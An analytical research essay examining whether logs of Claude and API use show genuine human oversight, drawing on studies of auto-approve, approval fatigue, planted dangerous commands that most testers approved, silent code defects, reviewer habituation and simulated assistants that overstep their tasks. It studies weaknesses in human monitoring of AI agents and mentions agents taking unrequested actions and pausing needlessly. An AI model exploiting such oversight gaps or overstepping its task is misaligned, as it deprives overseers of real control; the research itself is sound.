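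Researchers often want more than a percentage. They may want to know whether automation depends on the type of task, the size of the company or the customer's experience. Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), covers these questions by correcting the label of each record before the analysis begins:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of selection

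The second part applies only to the records that people labelled. If each record had a one-in-2,000 chance of selection, each human correction counts 2,000 times because it represents 2,000 records. Individual corrected labels can be far outside the valid range, such as −1,999 for a record that should be 0 or 1, but their averages are right. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression.

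The method lets researchers sample some kinds of record more often than others, as long as they know each record's probability of being chosen. This would help with the API, where augmentation is rare. A team could draw 250 of its 500 records from those the model had labelled as augmentation, and give each of them less weight in the calculation. A simple random sample would contain only about 60 such records, so the team would learn much more about how well the model recognises augmentation.

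Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so careless or inconsistent raters would add errors to the result. Both also require the researchers to choose which records people label. Conversations that users submit as feedback don't qualify, because users chose them and nobody knows how likely each one was to be included. Handa and colleagues' 90.7% is a useful rough guide to accuracy, but it can't be used to correct the automation share with either method.

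Comparing businesses with consumers would take a modest amount of work. With 500 randomly chosen chats and 500 API records, and a model as accurate as the one in the example, researchers could estimate the gap to within about four points, which would be enough to tell a gap of 30 points from one of 15.

Getting permission to read the records is harder. Anthropic could ask a random sample of API customers to take part, and let those who do not want outsiders to see their data label it themselves under the same written rules. Some would refuse, and those who agreed might be more careful than the rest. But customers know which requests belong to the same job, so they could label whole jobs as well as single records, which would reveal the errors that come from seeing only a fragment of a job.

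## Whether approvals and interruptions show real checking

Premise 5 is that signs of human involvement in the record show real checking. Some of these signs don't depend on a classifier's judgement, because the software directly records when a Claude Code user stops the agent or turns off its requests for permission. But these records don't show whether the user had studied the agent's work or hadn't looked at it.

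### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic compared new and experienced Claude Code users and tracked how use of the product changed over several months.

| Measure | From | To | Groups or dates compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions | Users with fewer than 50 sessions; users with 750 |
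| Interruptions by the user | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns | Users with about 10 sessions; more experienced users |
| Length of turn exceeded by only 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025; January 2026 |
| Interventions by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 per session | 3.3 per session | August 2025; December 2025 |

The third row describes extreme cases. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

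Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These pauses give users a chance to exercise judgement. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and counting pauses doesn't measure how much thought users put into their replies.

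Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company says cautiously that the figures indicate "some form of active monitoring". Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, went further and called the change "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy".

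### Whether the same people auto-approve and interrupt

The inference holds only if the two trends come from the same people, but Anthropic published them as separate averages, one per session and the other per turn. The next table shows two invented populations, each of which would produce the published figures if all sessions had the same number of turns.

| Population | Sessions on auto-approve | Turns interrupted with auto-approve on | Turns interrupted with it off | Turns interrupted overall |
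|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors, new users | 20% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Monitors, experienced users | 40% | 21% | 1% | 9% |
| Split, new users | 20% | 0% | 6.25% | 5% |
| Split, experienced users | 40% | 0% | 15% | 9% |

The monitors behave as Anthropic suggests. They watch closely whenever they turn auto-approve on, and the overall interruption rate rises only because they turn it on more often. In the split population, nobody who turns on auto-approve interrupts the agent, so all the interruptions come from sessions in which people still approve actions by hand. Real users are probably somewhere between these two groups. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approve.

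Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. Some of them may have used auto-approve heavily from their first week. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out.

Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer, which would leave more time for an interruption in each one even if the users watch no more closely. Claude Code asked permission for every action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

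Default settings clearly have a large effect on the time between interruptions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A researcher who saw only the timings might mistake the effect of the new default for a large increase in users' trust.

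Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If these shares hold for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns.

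The drop in staff interventions is just as ambiguous. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct. They would also have intervened less if they had stopped watching.

### What an approval proves

Commentators often cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The source, an engineering article titled *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does not give the sample or the period behind the figure. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

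A high approval rate can come from careful review as well as from approving without reading. Suppose an agent asks permission for 100 commands, three of them unsafe. A careful user reads all 100 and rejects those three. A distracted user rejects three at random. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careful user stops every unsafe command, while the distracted user has a 3% chance of stopping each one. If the agent had proposed no unsafe commands, a perfect reviewer would have approved all 100.

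Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its best evidence of inattention in ordinary use is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3% of individual commands. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a command that lists files. Some of the difference would therefore remain even if users read both with equal care.

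Users may also be unable to judge a command they do read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with how agents handle files and links 31 of them to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products are a single line containing a raw command. Attentive users of such a product could still lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

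Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said before the experiment that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The same reasons could explain the rise in auto-approve, which Anthropic describes as "a steady accumulation of trust".

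### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can tell careful approval from careless approval by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. These experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it independently.

In the largest recent study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

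These results can be used to estimate how much approval reduces risk. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. About 0.9 of every 1,000 approved commands would then be dangerous, only about a tenth fewer than without approval.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially those about resisting hidden instructions from attackers.

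People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and only about 6% of the necessary ones.

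Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts and spent about eight seconds on each. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Some approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome, while only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. The two experiments suggest that approval prompts can work when they are few and clear, though the participants and tasks differed too much to show which advantage mattered most.

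Reviewing finished work is harder than judging a single action. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not detect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but failed to do so. The researchers traced what happened in 71 such cases.

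| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28, including two by another route |

A log that recorded only whether people did any extra checking would give a figure of 92%, but they fixed just 39% of the defects. Asking participants how confident they were wouldn't have helped much either, because they answered four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating.

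Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking in about 92% of cases in both rounds. The improvement came mainly from recognising defects more often. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

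Better detection was associated with programming skill but not with experience using AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that people become better supervisors just by using an agent often. The skill gap also matters when comparing businesses with consumers, because the same number of clicks could represent much more effective checking if a company's reviewers know the subject better than a typical private user.

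Better displays don't necessarily help people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In their first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order when the basket contained only two. The researchers later designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped 12 participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

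These are small studies of short tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the experimental research on oversight for using artificial tasks and indirect measures. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have done more checking on more serious work. The experiments are better evidence that people can be visibly active without checking effectively than of how often this happens at work.

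### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI agents in their real work. Across 11,429 reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience.

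Either growing carelessness or better code would explain this. The researchers favour carelessness, partly because they think a reviewer with justified trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely. But a reviewer who inspected just as closely would still make fewer comments on better code.

Other evidence fits Yu and colleagues' view somewhat better. Approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, whereas improvements to the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers at the same time. Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the period. Still, they had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that higher approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

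Recorded times can also be misleading. In their data, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers weren't reading for all of that time, and the researchers think most of the increase came from requests waiting longer in a queue.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Timing was much more informative in a case that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023. The US health insurer Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx to find claims in which the patient's diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the denials, so a qualified person had formally made every decision.

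Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

The number of decisions would have raised doubts even without the timings. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken more than 2,000 hours, several times what a full-time employee works in that period.

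Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with a trial set for 30 November 2027.

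PxDx matched codes against a list and was not a language model, but a usage log could contain the same kind of nominal review. A classifier that labels whether a human approved each denial would correctly label all 300,000 as human-approved, even though the review was nominal.

### Telling checking from clicking

Four quantities would help researchers distinguish the two.

| Quantity | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
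|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each decision | A person who had no time to read the material did not review it | The person may have been doing something else, and a clearer display can shorten the reading |
| Rejection rate | The person does not approve everything | It falls when the AI improves, and it includes rejections made at random or as a matter of taste |
| Edits and specific comments | The person read at least the part they changed or criticised | Good work needs few edits |
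| Planted errors caught | How often the review stops a known error | The result depends on how difficult the errors are and whether people suspect a test |

Review time is most useful for identifying decisions made too quickly to involve real checking. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but a ten-minute decision may include a break. Longer times are still some evidence of care when the task is the same. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. The speed of their typing and mouse movements made no difference, so measuring activity would have missed the most useful signal.

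Catching planted errors is the most direct evidence of real checking, but it must be compared with how often the same people reject good work, because someone who refuses everything would catch every error. The difference between the two rejection rates is a simple measure of judgement. In Yan's experiment it was about 54 percentage points. Anthropic didn't publish how often its testers refused safe commands, but if they did so 3% of the time, like ordinary users, the difference would be about 11 points overall. It would fall from about 14 points early in a session to about 2 after 50 or more prompts.

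Companies could run such tests on their own reviewers by planting harmless errors and removing them before the work goes out. They would need a fair number of errors, since 100 would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points if the true catch rate were 50%. No published figures of this kind compare businesses with consumers, so Premise 5 remains unsupported for the comparison it is meant to help explain.

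### Whether rules should require approval of every action

Drawing on its February study, Anthropic argued that requiring humans to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

The later experiments support this conclusion more strongly than the Claude Code records did. If people refuse only one in 20 dangerous commands after a long series of prompts, a law that adds more prompts could make each one less useful. In Yan's experiment, one group was asked to approve all 18 actions, while another saw only the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the second 53.9%, so asking about every action brought at most a modest benefit.

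But the February data cannot show that the alternative is safe, because they don't count the errors that monitoring caught or missed. Experienced users' choice of auto-approve is evidence of what they find convenient, but a rule might exist to protect other people, such as customers whose records the agent can delete. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the results before releasing them. In medicine, law or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

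*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess an agent's actions while it is working, because its errors can be serious or irreversible and reviewing outputs does not reliably catch them. Someone who watches closely and can stop the agent in time would meet this requirement, even without approving every step.

Anthropic has since compared outcomes in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also leave out sessions that the systems never flagged. A fairer test would randomly assign people to approve every action, approve only risky ones or monitor the agent as it works, and then count the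 harm in each group.

Even strong evidence against requiring approval for every action would not rule out narrower rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. A regulator could require approval for such actions, with a plain description of the consequences, and exempt routine commands.

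## Human checking that the log does not record

Premise 6 is that checks that the usage log does not record do not matter, either because they are rare or because businesses and consumers make them about equally often. Relying on the log alone can lead to errors in two directions.

Work that looks unattended may get a careful review later, as with the retailer whose editor reads product descriptions that a program requested overnight. An insurer's claims handlers could also check overnight summaries against the original files before deciding anything, and a programmer could review an agent's code before adding it to a product.

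A user may not check the final output of a conversation that looks collaborative. A consultant could spend 12 rounds refining a market report with Claude, then send the client the last version without reading it and miss a statistic Claude invented in the final round. The classifier would probably label this conversation task iteration. The earlier rounds would be evidence that the consultant read previous drafts, but not that they read the one the client received.

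Anthropic's reports differ in how much they account for human review after Claude answers. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that Claude's output on the API "flows directly to end users or downstream systems", although an API record ends with Claude's answer. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that an agent that appears autonomous on the API "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". The two statements are compatible if the "end users" include employees who check what they receive.

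With later review, businesses could check as large a share of their AI jobs as consumers do, even though they automate more. In November 2025, automation made up about 75% of API records and 45% of chats. If each record is one job and people check every job outside the automation group, consumers who also check a third of their automated jobs check 70 jobs out of 100. Businesses would reach the same total by reviewing 60% of their automated jobs. The log does not record the share they review, which could be 10% or nearly all.

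### What teams that run agents report

Researchers can ask the people who build and use these systems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main survey results cover 86 agents that organisations had put into production or were piloting.

The results suggest a good deal of human involvement. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About 92% of the systems served people rather than other software, and 52% served the organisation's employees. Some teams released agents internally first because mistakes would do less damage and people were more available to oversee the agents. Even customer-facing agents typically supported experts, who made the final check on the output.

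Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work without anyone waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. So if a log records an agent working at 3 a.m. with no person present, someone may still have reviewed the work at 9 a.m.

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of teams depended mainly on human evaluation to judge whether their agents worked well. This would include having an expert rate a sample of answers before a release, so the figure does not measure how much of the agents' output people check. An agent can also serve a human user without being overseen, since a bank's customer, for example, may have no way to tell whether a chatbot's answer is wrong.

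The survey counts systems, while the API figures count requests. Suppose nine systems each produce 1,000 outputs a day, all of them reviewed, while a tenth produces 91,000 with no review. Then 90% of the systems have full review, but only 9% of the outputs are reviewed. Real systems vary at least this much in size: 43% of those surveyed served hundreds of users, and 26% served from tens of thousands to more than a million a day. So most outputs could go unchecked even if most teams check theirs.

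The teams in the sample may also be more careful than average. Pan and colleagues recruited through an agent conference, an online course and professional networks, and interviewed teams whose companies allowed it. Teams with weak controls have less reason to volunteer. The researchers present their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

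### What developers do before and after a session

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

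Developers also supervised the agent before the first request by writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete, or restricting the code libraries it could use. A classifier might detect some of these instructions in a session, but it would not detect a developer comparing the old and new code in another program.

The interviews also describe work that would look more closely supervised than it was. Developers often drafted a plan with the agent over several rounds, which a classifier could well label "task iteration". Some then checked the plan instead of the code, trusting that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary. One developer said of a feature shipped in Go, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but had not known the programming language a month earlier and so was poorly placed to recognise a mistake.

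How closely the developers checked code depended on its purpose. One was happy with "letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A session's log could therefore look the same whether someone read the result line by line or nobody read it at all.

The interviews are good evidence that these kinds of checking exist, but they cannot show how common they are. People may describe their best habits in an interview, and the 17 participants were heavy users at well-resourced firms. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to leave checking until the end.

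### Review as a regular job

Some organisations assign people to read AI conversations after they have ended. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course. The course gave 159 students an AI assistant for their weekly exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversations to look for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two rounds of workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

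A company that hosted the assistant would see students asking for help, and would probably label many of the conversations "learning". It would not see the tutors, who worked in a separate interface and added nothing to the chats. The researchers call the tutors' kind of checking asynchronous oversight, in which people review a system's work periodically instead of watching it live. They expect it to become more common because it can cover more AI activity than live supervision.

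Such a review may still cover only part of the work. If every student had one conversation a week and each tutor reviewed five, the tutors would read 40 of 159 conversations, or about a quarter. The review may also have little effect. The lecturer changed the assistant only once during the study, wanting to establish the quality of the tutors' feedback first. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments mattered. The researchers made six changes to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. Both helped, but the tutors still doubted their impact. An organisation could truthfully report weekly human review even if the reviewers had almost no causal power, in Sterz and colleagues' sense.

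Checking every output may not be the best way to oversee an AI system. In an earlier staged exercise, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. A measure based only on the share of outputs that somebody opened would still give the highest score to checking every answer.

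The tutors' study examined how people experience oversight work, so it cannot show how many errors they caught. It followed eight advanced computing students on one course, and the researchers say their findings are specific to that task.

### Counting reviews in public code repositories

Software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, leave a public record of many reviews, so researchers can count them without relying on anyone's memory. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed another 23%. A person took part in reviewing about 16%.

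Human programmers' work often goes unreviewed too, so this alone doesn't show that oversight has collapsed. The next table compares agents and people within the same repositories, using Duma and colleagues' counts.

| Recorded review | 9,616 pull requests by agents | 5,574 pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human reviewers only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
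| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. About 26% of human comments on the agents' work were commands to AI tools, such as an instruction to fix an error, compared with 2% on people's work. Someone who gives such an instruction may have found the error themselves or may be passing on another tool's warning. Most of the other human comments were classed as human review, a category that included both detailed criticism and a bare "thanks".

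The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review also depended heavily on the choice of repositories, at 29% in the shared repositories and about 74% in the rest. No single figure from public code can substitute for a measure of how often businesses review API output.

Someone may have checked an agent's change even if the log records no review. The programmer who started the agent may have read the code before submitting it, or colleagues may have discussed it in a meeting. The project may also have rejected the change, so nobody needed to review it further. When a person writes a change that goes unreviewed, at least one human, its author, has usually thought about the code.

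Human review of agent-written code seems to be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of repositories with agent-written pull requests accepted all of those requests without review in May 2025, but only 13% did in February 2026. Projects still accepted agents' changes faster than people's in every month of the study, perhaps because reviewers took less care or because the agents' changes were simpler. According to the study, its measures may also miss the depth of a review and anything that happened off the site.

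Counting rounds of review has a similar weakness. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have been more demanding with AI-generated code, or that code may have needed more corrections. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more broadly that such studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

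### The survey linked to usage records

Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a random sample of up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions.

People with a higher automation share were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey, especially their pay and their chances of finding a job. They were also more likely to say AI had raised the market value of their skills. They reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else, although Anthropic warns that people can lose skills without noticing.

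The published results do not cover whether people read, tested or corrected Claude's work before using it. Someone could be optimistic because they delegate carefully and verify the results, or because they have not yet discovered the errors.

One more question could test whether people who delegate whole tasks check less: "The last time Claude finished a task for you, what did you do before using the result?" With 9,700 answers, researchers could estimate the difference between the more automated half of the sample and the other half to within about two percentage points. But some people would overstate how carefully they checked, and each person's automation share is a rough estimate. For someone who delegates half of all sessions, a sample of 20 sessions gives a margin of error of about 22 points. This error would make any real relationship between delegating and checking look weaker.

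Computing and mathematics workers made up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employees, and people who completed the survey may differ from those who ignored it. The survey also left out API traffic, so it could not have compared use by people at a keyboard to use by programs that run without a user.

### Checkpoints in an agent's code

Another approach is to inspect the software that runs an agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Each AutoGen agent has a human-input setting with three values. "Always" makes the agent ask a person after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until someone tells it to stop, and "never" means it does not wait for anyone.

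Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen and scored five features, including how each application kept people involved. They agreed that two applications always consulted the user, one did so only about when to stop, and seven never did. Before they settled on joint scores, their Fleiss' kappa for this feature was 0.65, just under the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions. Ten applications are also too few to describe agents in general.

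An inspector can do this without running the agent or reading anyone's conversations, so it is useful where privacy rules keep researchers from reading the logs. But a checkpoint in the code only creates an opportunity for oversight. Even when the checkpoint is set to "always", the agent can continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. One agent may also consult a person while directing several others that do not. An application that never consults anyone may still send its output to a human editor, and this may not be visible in its code.

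### Figures that companies could report

Employers can see much more than an AI provider or an outside researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. With small changes, four of them would also suit other businesses.

| Measure | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What the AI contributed to each decision and how people oversaw it | Staff may understate the AI's role |
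| Time spent on oversight | Hours spent reviewing AI output, measured by software | Time is not the same as attention, and staff may object to the tracking |
| Defects by level of review | Whether people reviewed an output, what faults it had and when someone found them | Faults in work that nobody examines may never come to light |
| Permission lists | Actions the AI may take with and without human approval | The list gives the rules, not what people do |

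The defect measure is the most useful for judging oversight because it connects a review to its result. A company would tag a random sample of outputs, record who reviewed them and how, and note any defects found during review or after release. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more work than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies.

If staff send their riskiest work for the most thorough review, that work may have the most defects even if the review helps. The company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar outputs to a light or a thorough review, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

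Companies may not want to publish such figures. Chan and colleagues rate the defect data as moderately to highly sensitive and the data on major decisions as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with industry-wide totals. An auditor would still have to check the reports, since a company with weak oversight has a reason to overstate it.

### Following outputs after they leave the log

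The most direct test of premise 6 would be to follow a sample of outputs and find out what people did with them. For API customers, a study could work like this:

1. Each customer groups its requests into jobs, since the provider cannot reliably link them, and researchers choose jobs at random.
2. The customer's software attaches a random code to each chosen output and keeps the code as the output moves through the company.
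3. For a fixed period, such as 30 days, the customer records whether anyone opened, changed, approved or rejected the output before its use, and whether anyone later found an error.
4. The provider supplies the collaboration label for each code, and the customer returns only the number of jobs with each combination of label and outcome.

A random sample of 1,000 jobs would show what share had a human review, to within about three percentage points. Some customers could also plant harmless errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

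Consumers rarely have a system that records what they do with an answer, so researchers would have to ask a random sample of them, perhaps the next day, whether and how they checked it. Researchers should also ask employees who receive API output the same question. Otherwise, a difference between businesses and consumers might arise because the business data came from records and the consumer data from memory.

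Anthropic's existing practice would permit part of this. Its survey shows that the company can link outside information to usage records and publish results for groups. But Appel and colleagues applied a minimum of 15 conversations and five accounts. Under that rule, Anthropic could publish nothing from a pilot with four companies without special permission, and a breakdown by industry would need at least five customers in every published combination of label and outcome.

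Consent is harder, because a company's outputs often contain information about its own clients. The tutors' study offers a partial model. The university told students in advance that tutors would review their conversations, removed their names, and let them decline or withdraw consent. The researchers left the conversations out of the published data. In a business study, the matching could take place inside the customer's own systems so that no client's file had to leave them.

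Some companies would still refuse, and those with little oversight would have the most to lose by agreeing. The provider could use records it already holds to compare the automation shares of companies that took part and companies that declined. Similar shares would be mildly reassuring, but they would not prove that the two groups check their work equally well.

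## How much of the business–consumer gap comes from the method

Tracking what happens to outputs after they leave the log would require the consent of many customers. Anthropic's published figures already allow an easier test of how much the gap between API traffic and consumer chat changes when the same records are counted, grouped or weighted differently.

### The two series

Anthropic has published chat figures since its first study and API figures since the August 2025 sample. The February 2026 chat figures below come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which summarizes the March edition.

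| Sample | Chat, automation | Chat, augmentation | API, automation | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | No sample | |
| August 2025 | 49% | About 47% | 77% | Newer classifier |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% | Newer classifier |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Lower, but no percentage in the main text | Newer list of occupations |

The gap between the API and chat was 28 percentage points in August and about 30 in November, about four times as large as either of two differences between groups of Claude users. In the February data, the directive and feedback loop shares listed by Business Data Solutions add up to 49.8% for people who had joined within the previous six months and 41.5% for everyone else. Among the people Anthropic surveyed for its June 2026 edition, women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than that of men in similar occupations.

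Anthropic reported a sharp fall in API automation for February, which is harder to interpret because most of the lost share seems to have gone to records that fit neither automation nor augmentation. If automation fell to 60%, augmentation rose to 14% and the other 26% went unlabelled, the gap in automation between the API and chat would shrink to 16 points. But among labelled records alone, automation would be 81% on the API and 45% on chat, a gap of about 36 points.

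The fall in the automation share that winter could have happened without businesses taking work back from the AI. Claude Code, which splits jobs into small requests, was growing, and this could have lowered the share without any change in supervision if the classifier could not place many of those requests. Over the same three months, sales outreach and market trading, which Anthropic describes as emerging automation patterns, at least doubled their shares of API work.

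The June 2026 edition describes automation, but its main text gives no new overall share for chat or the API. Its sampling also changed, so a later figure would not exactly continue the old series. November 2025 is therefore the best month for testing the gap.

### The gap under other ways of counting

The next table recalculates the comparison from the published numbers.

| Sample and measure | API | Chat | Gap |
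|---|---|---|---|
| August, automation share of all records | 77% | 49% | 28 points |
| August, automation share of labelled records only | 87% | 51% | About 36 points |
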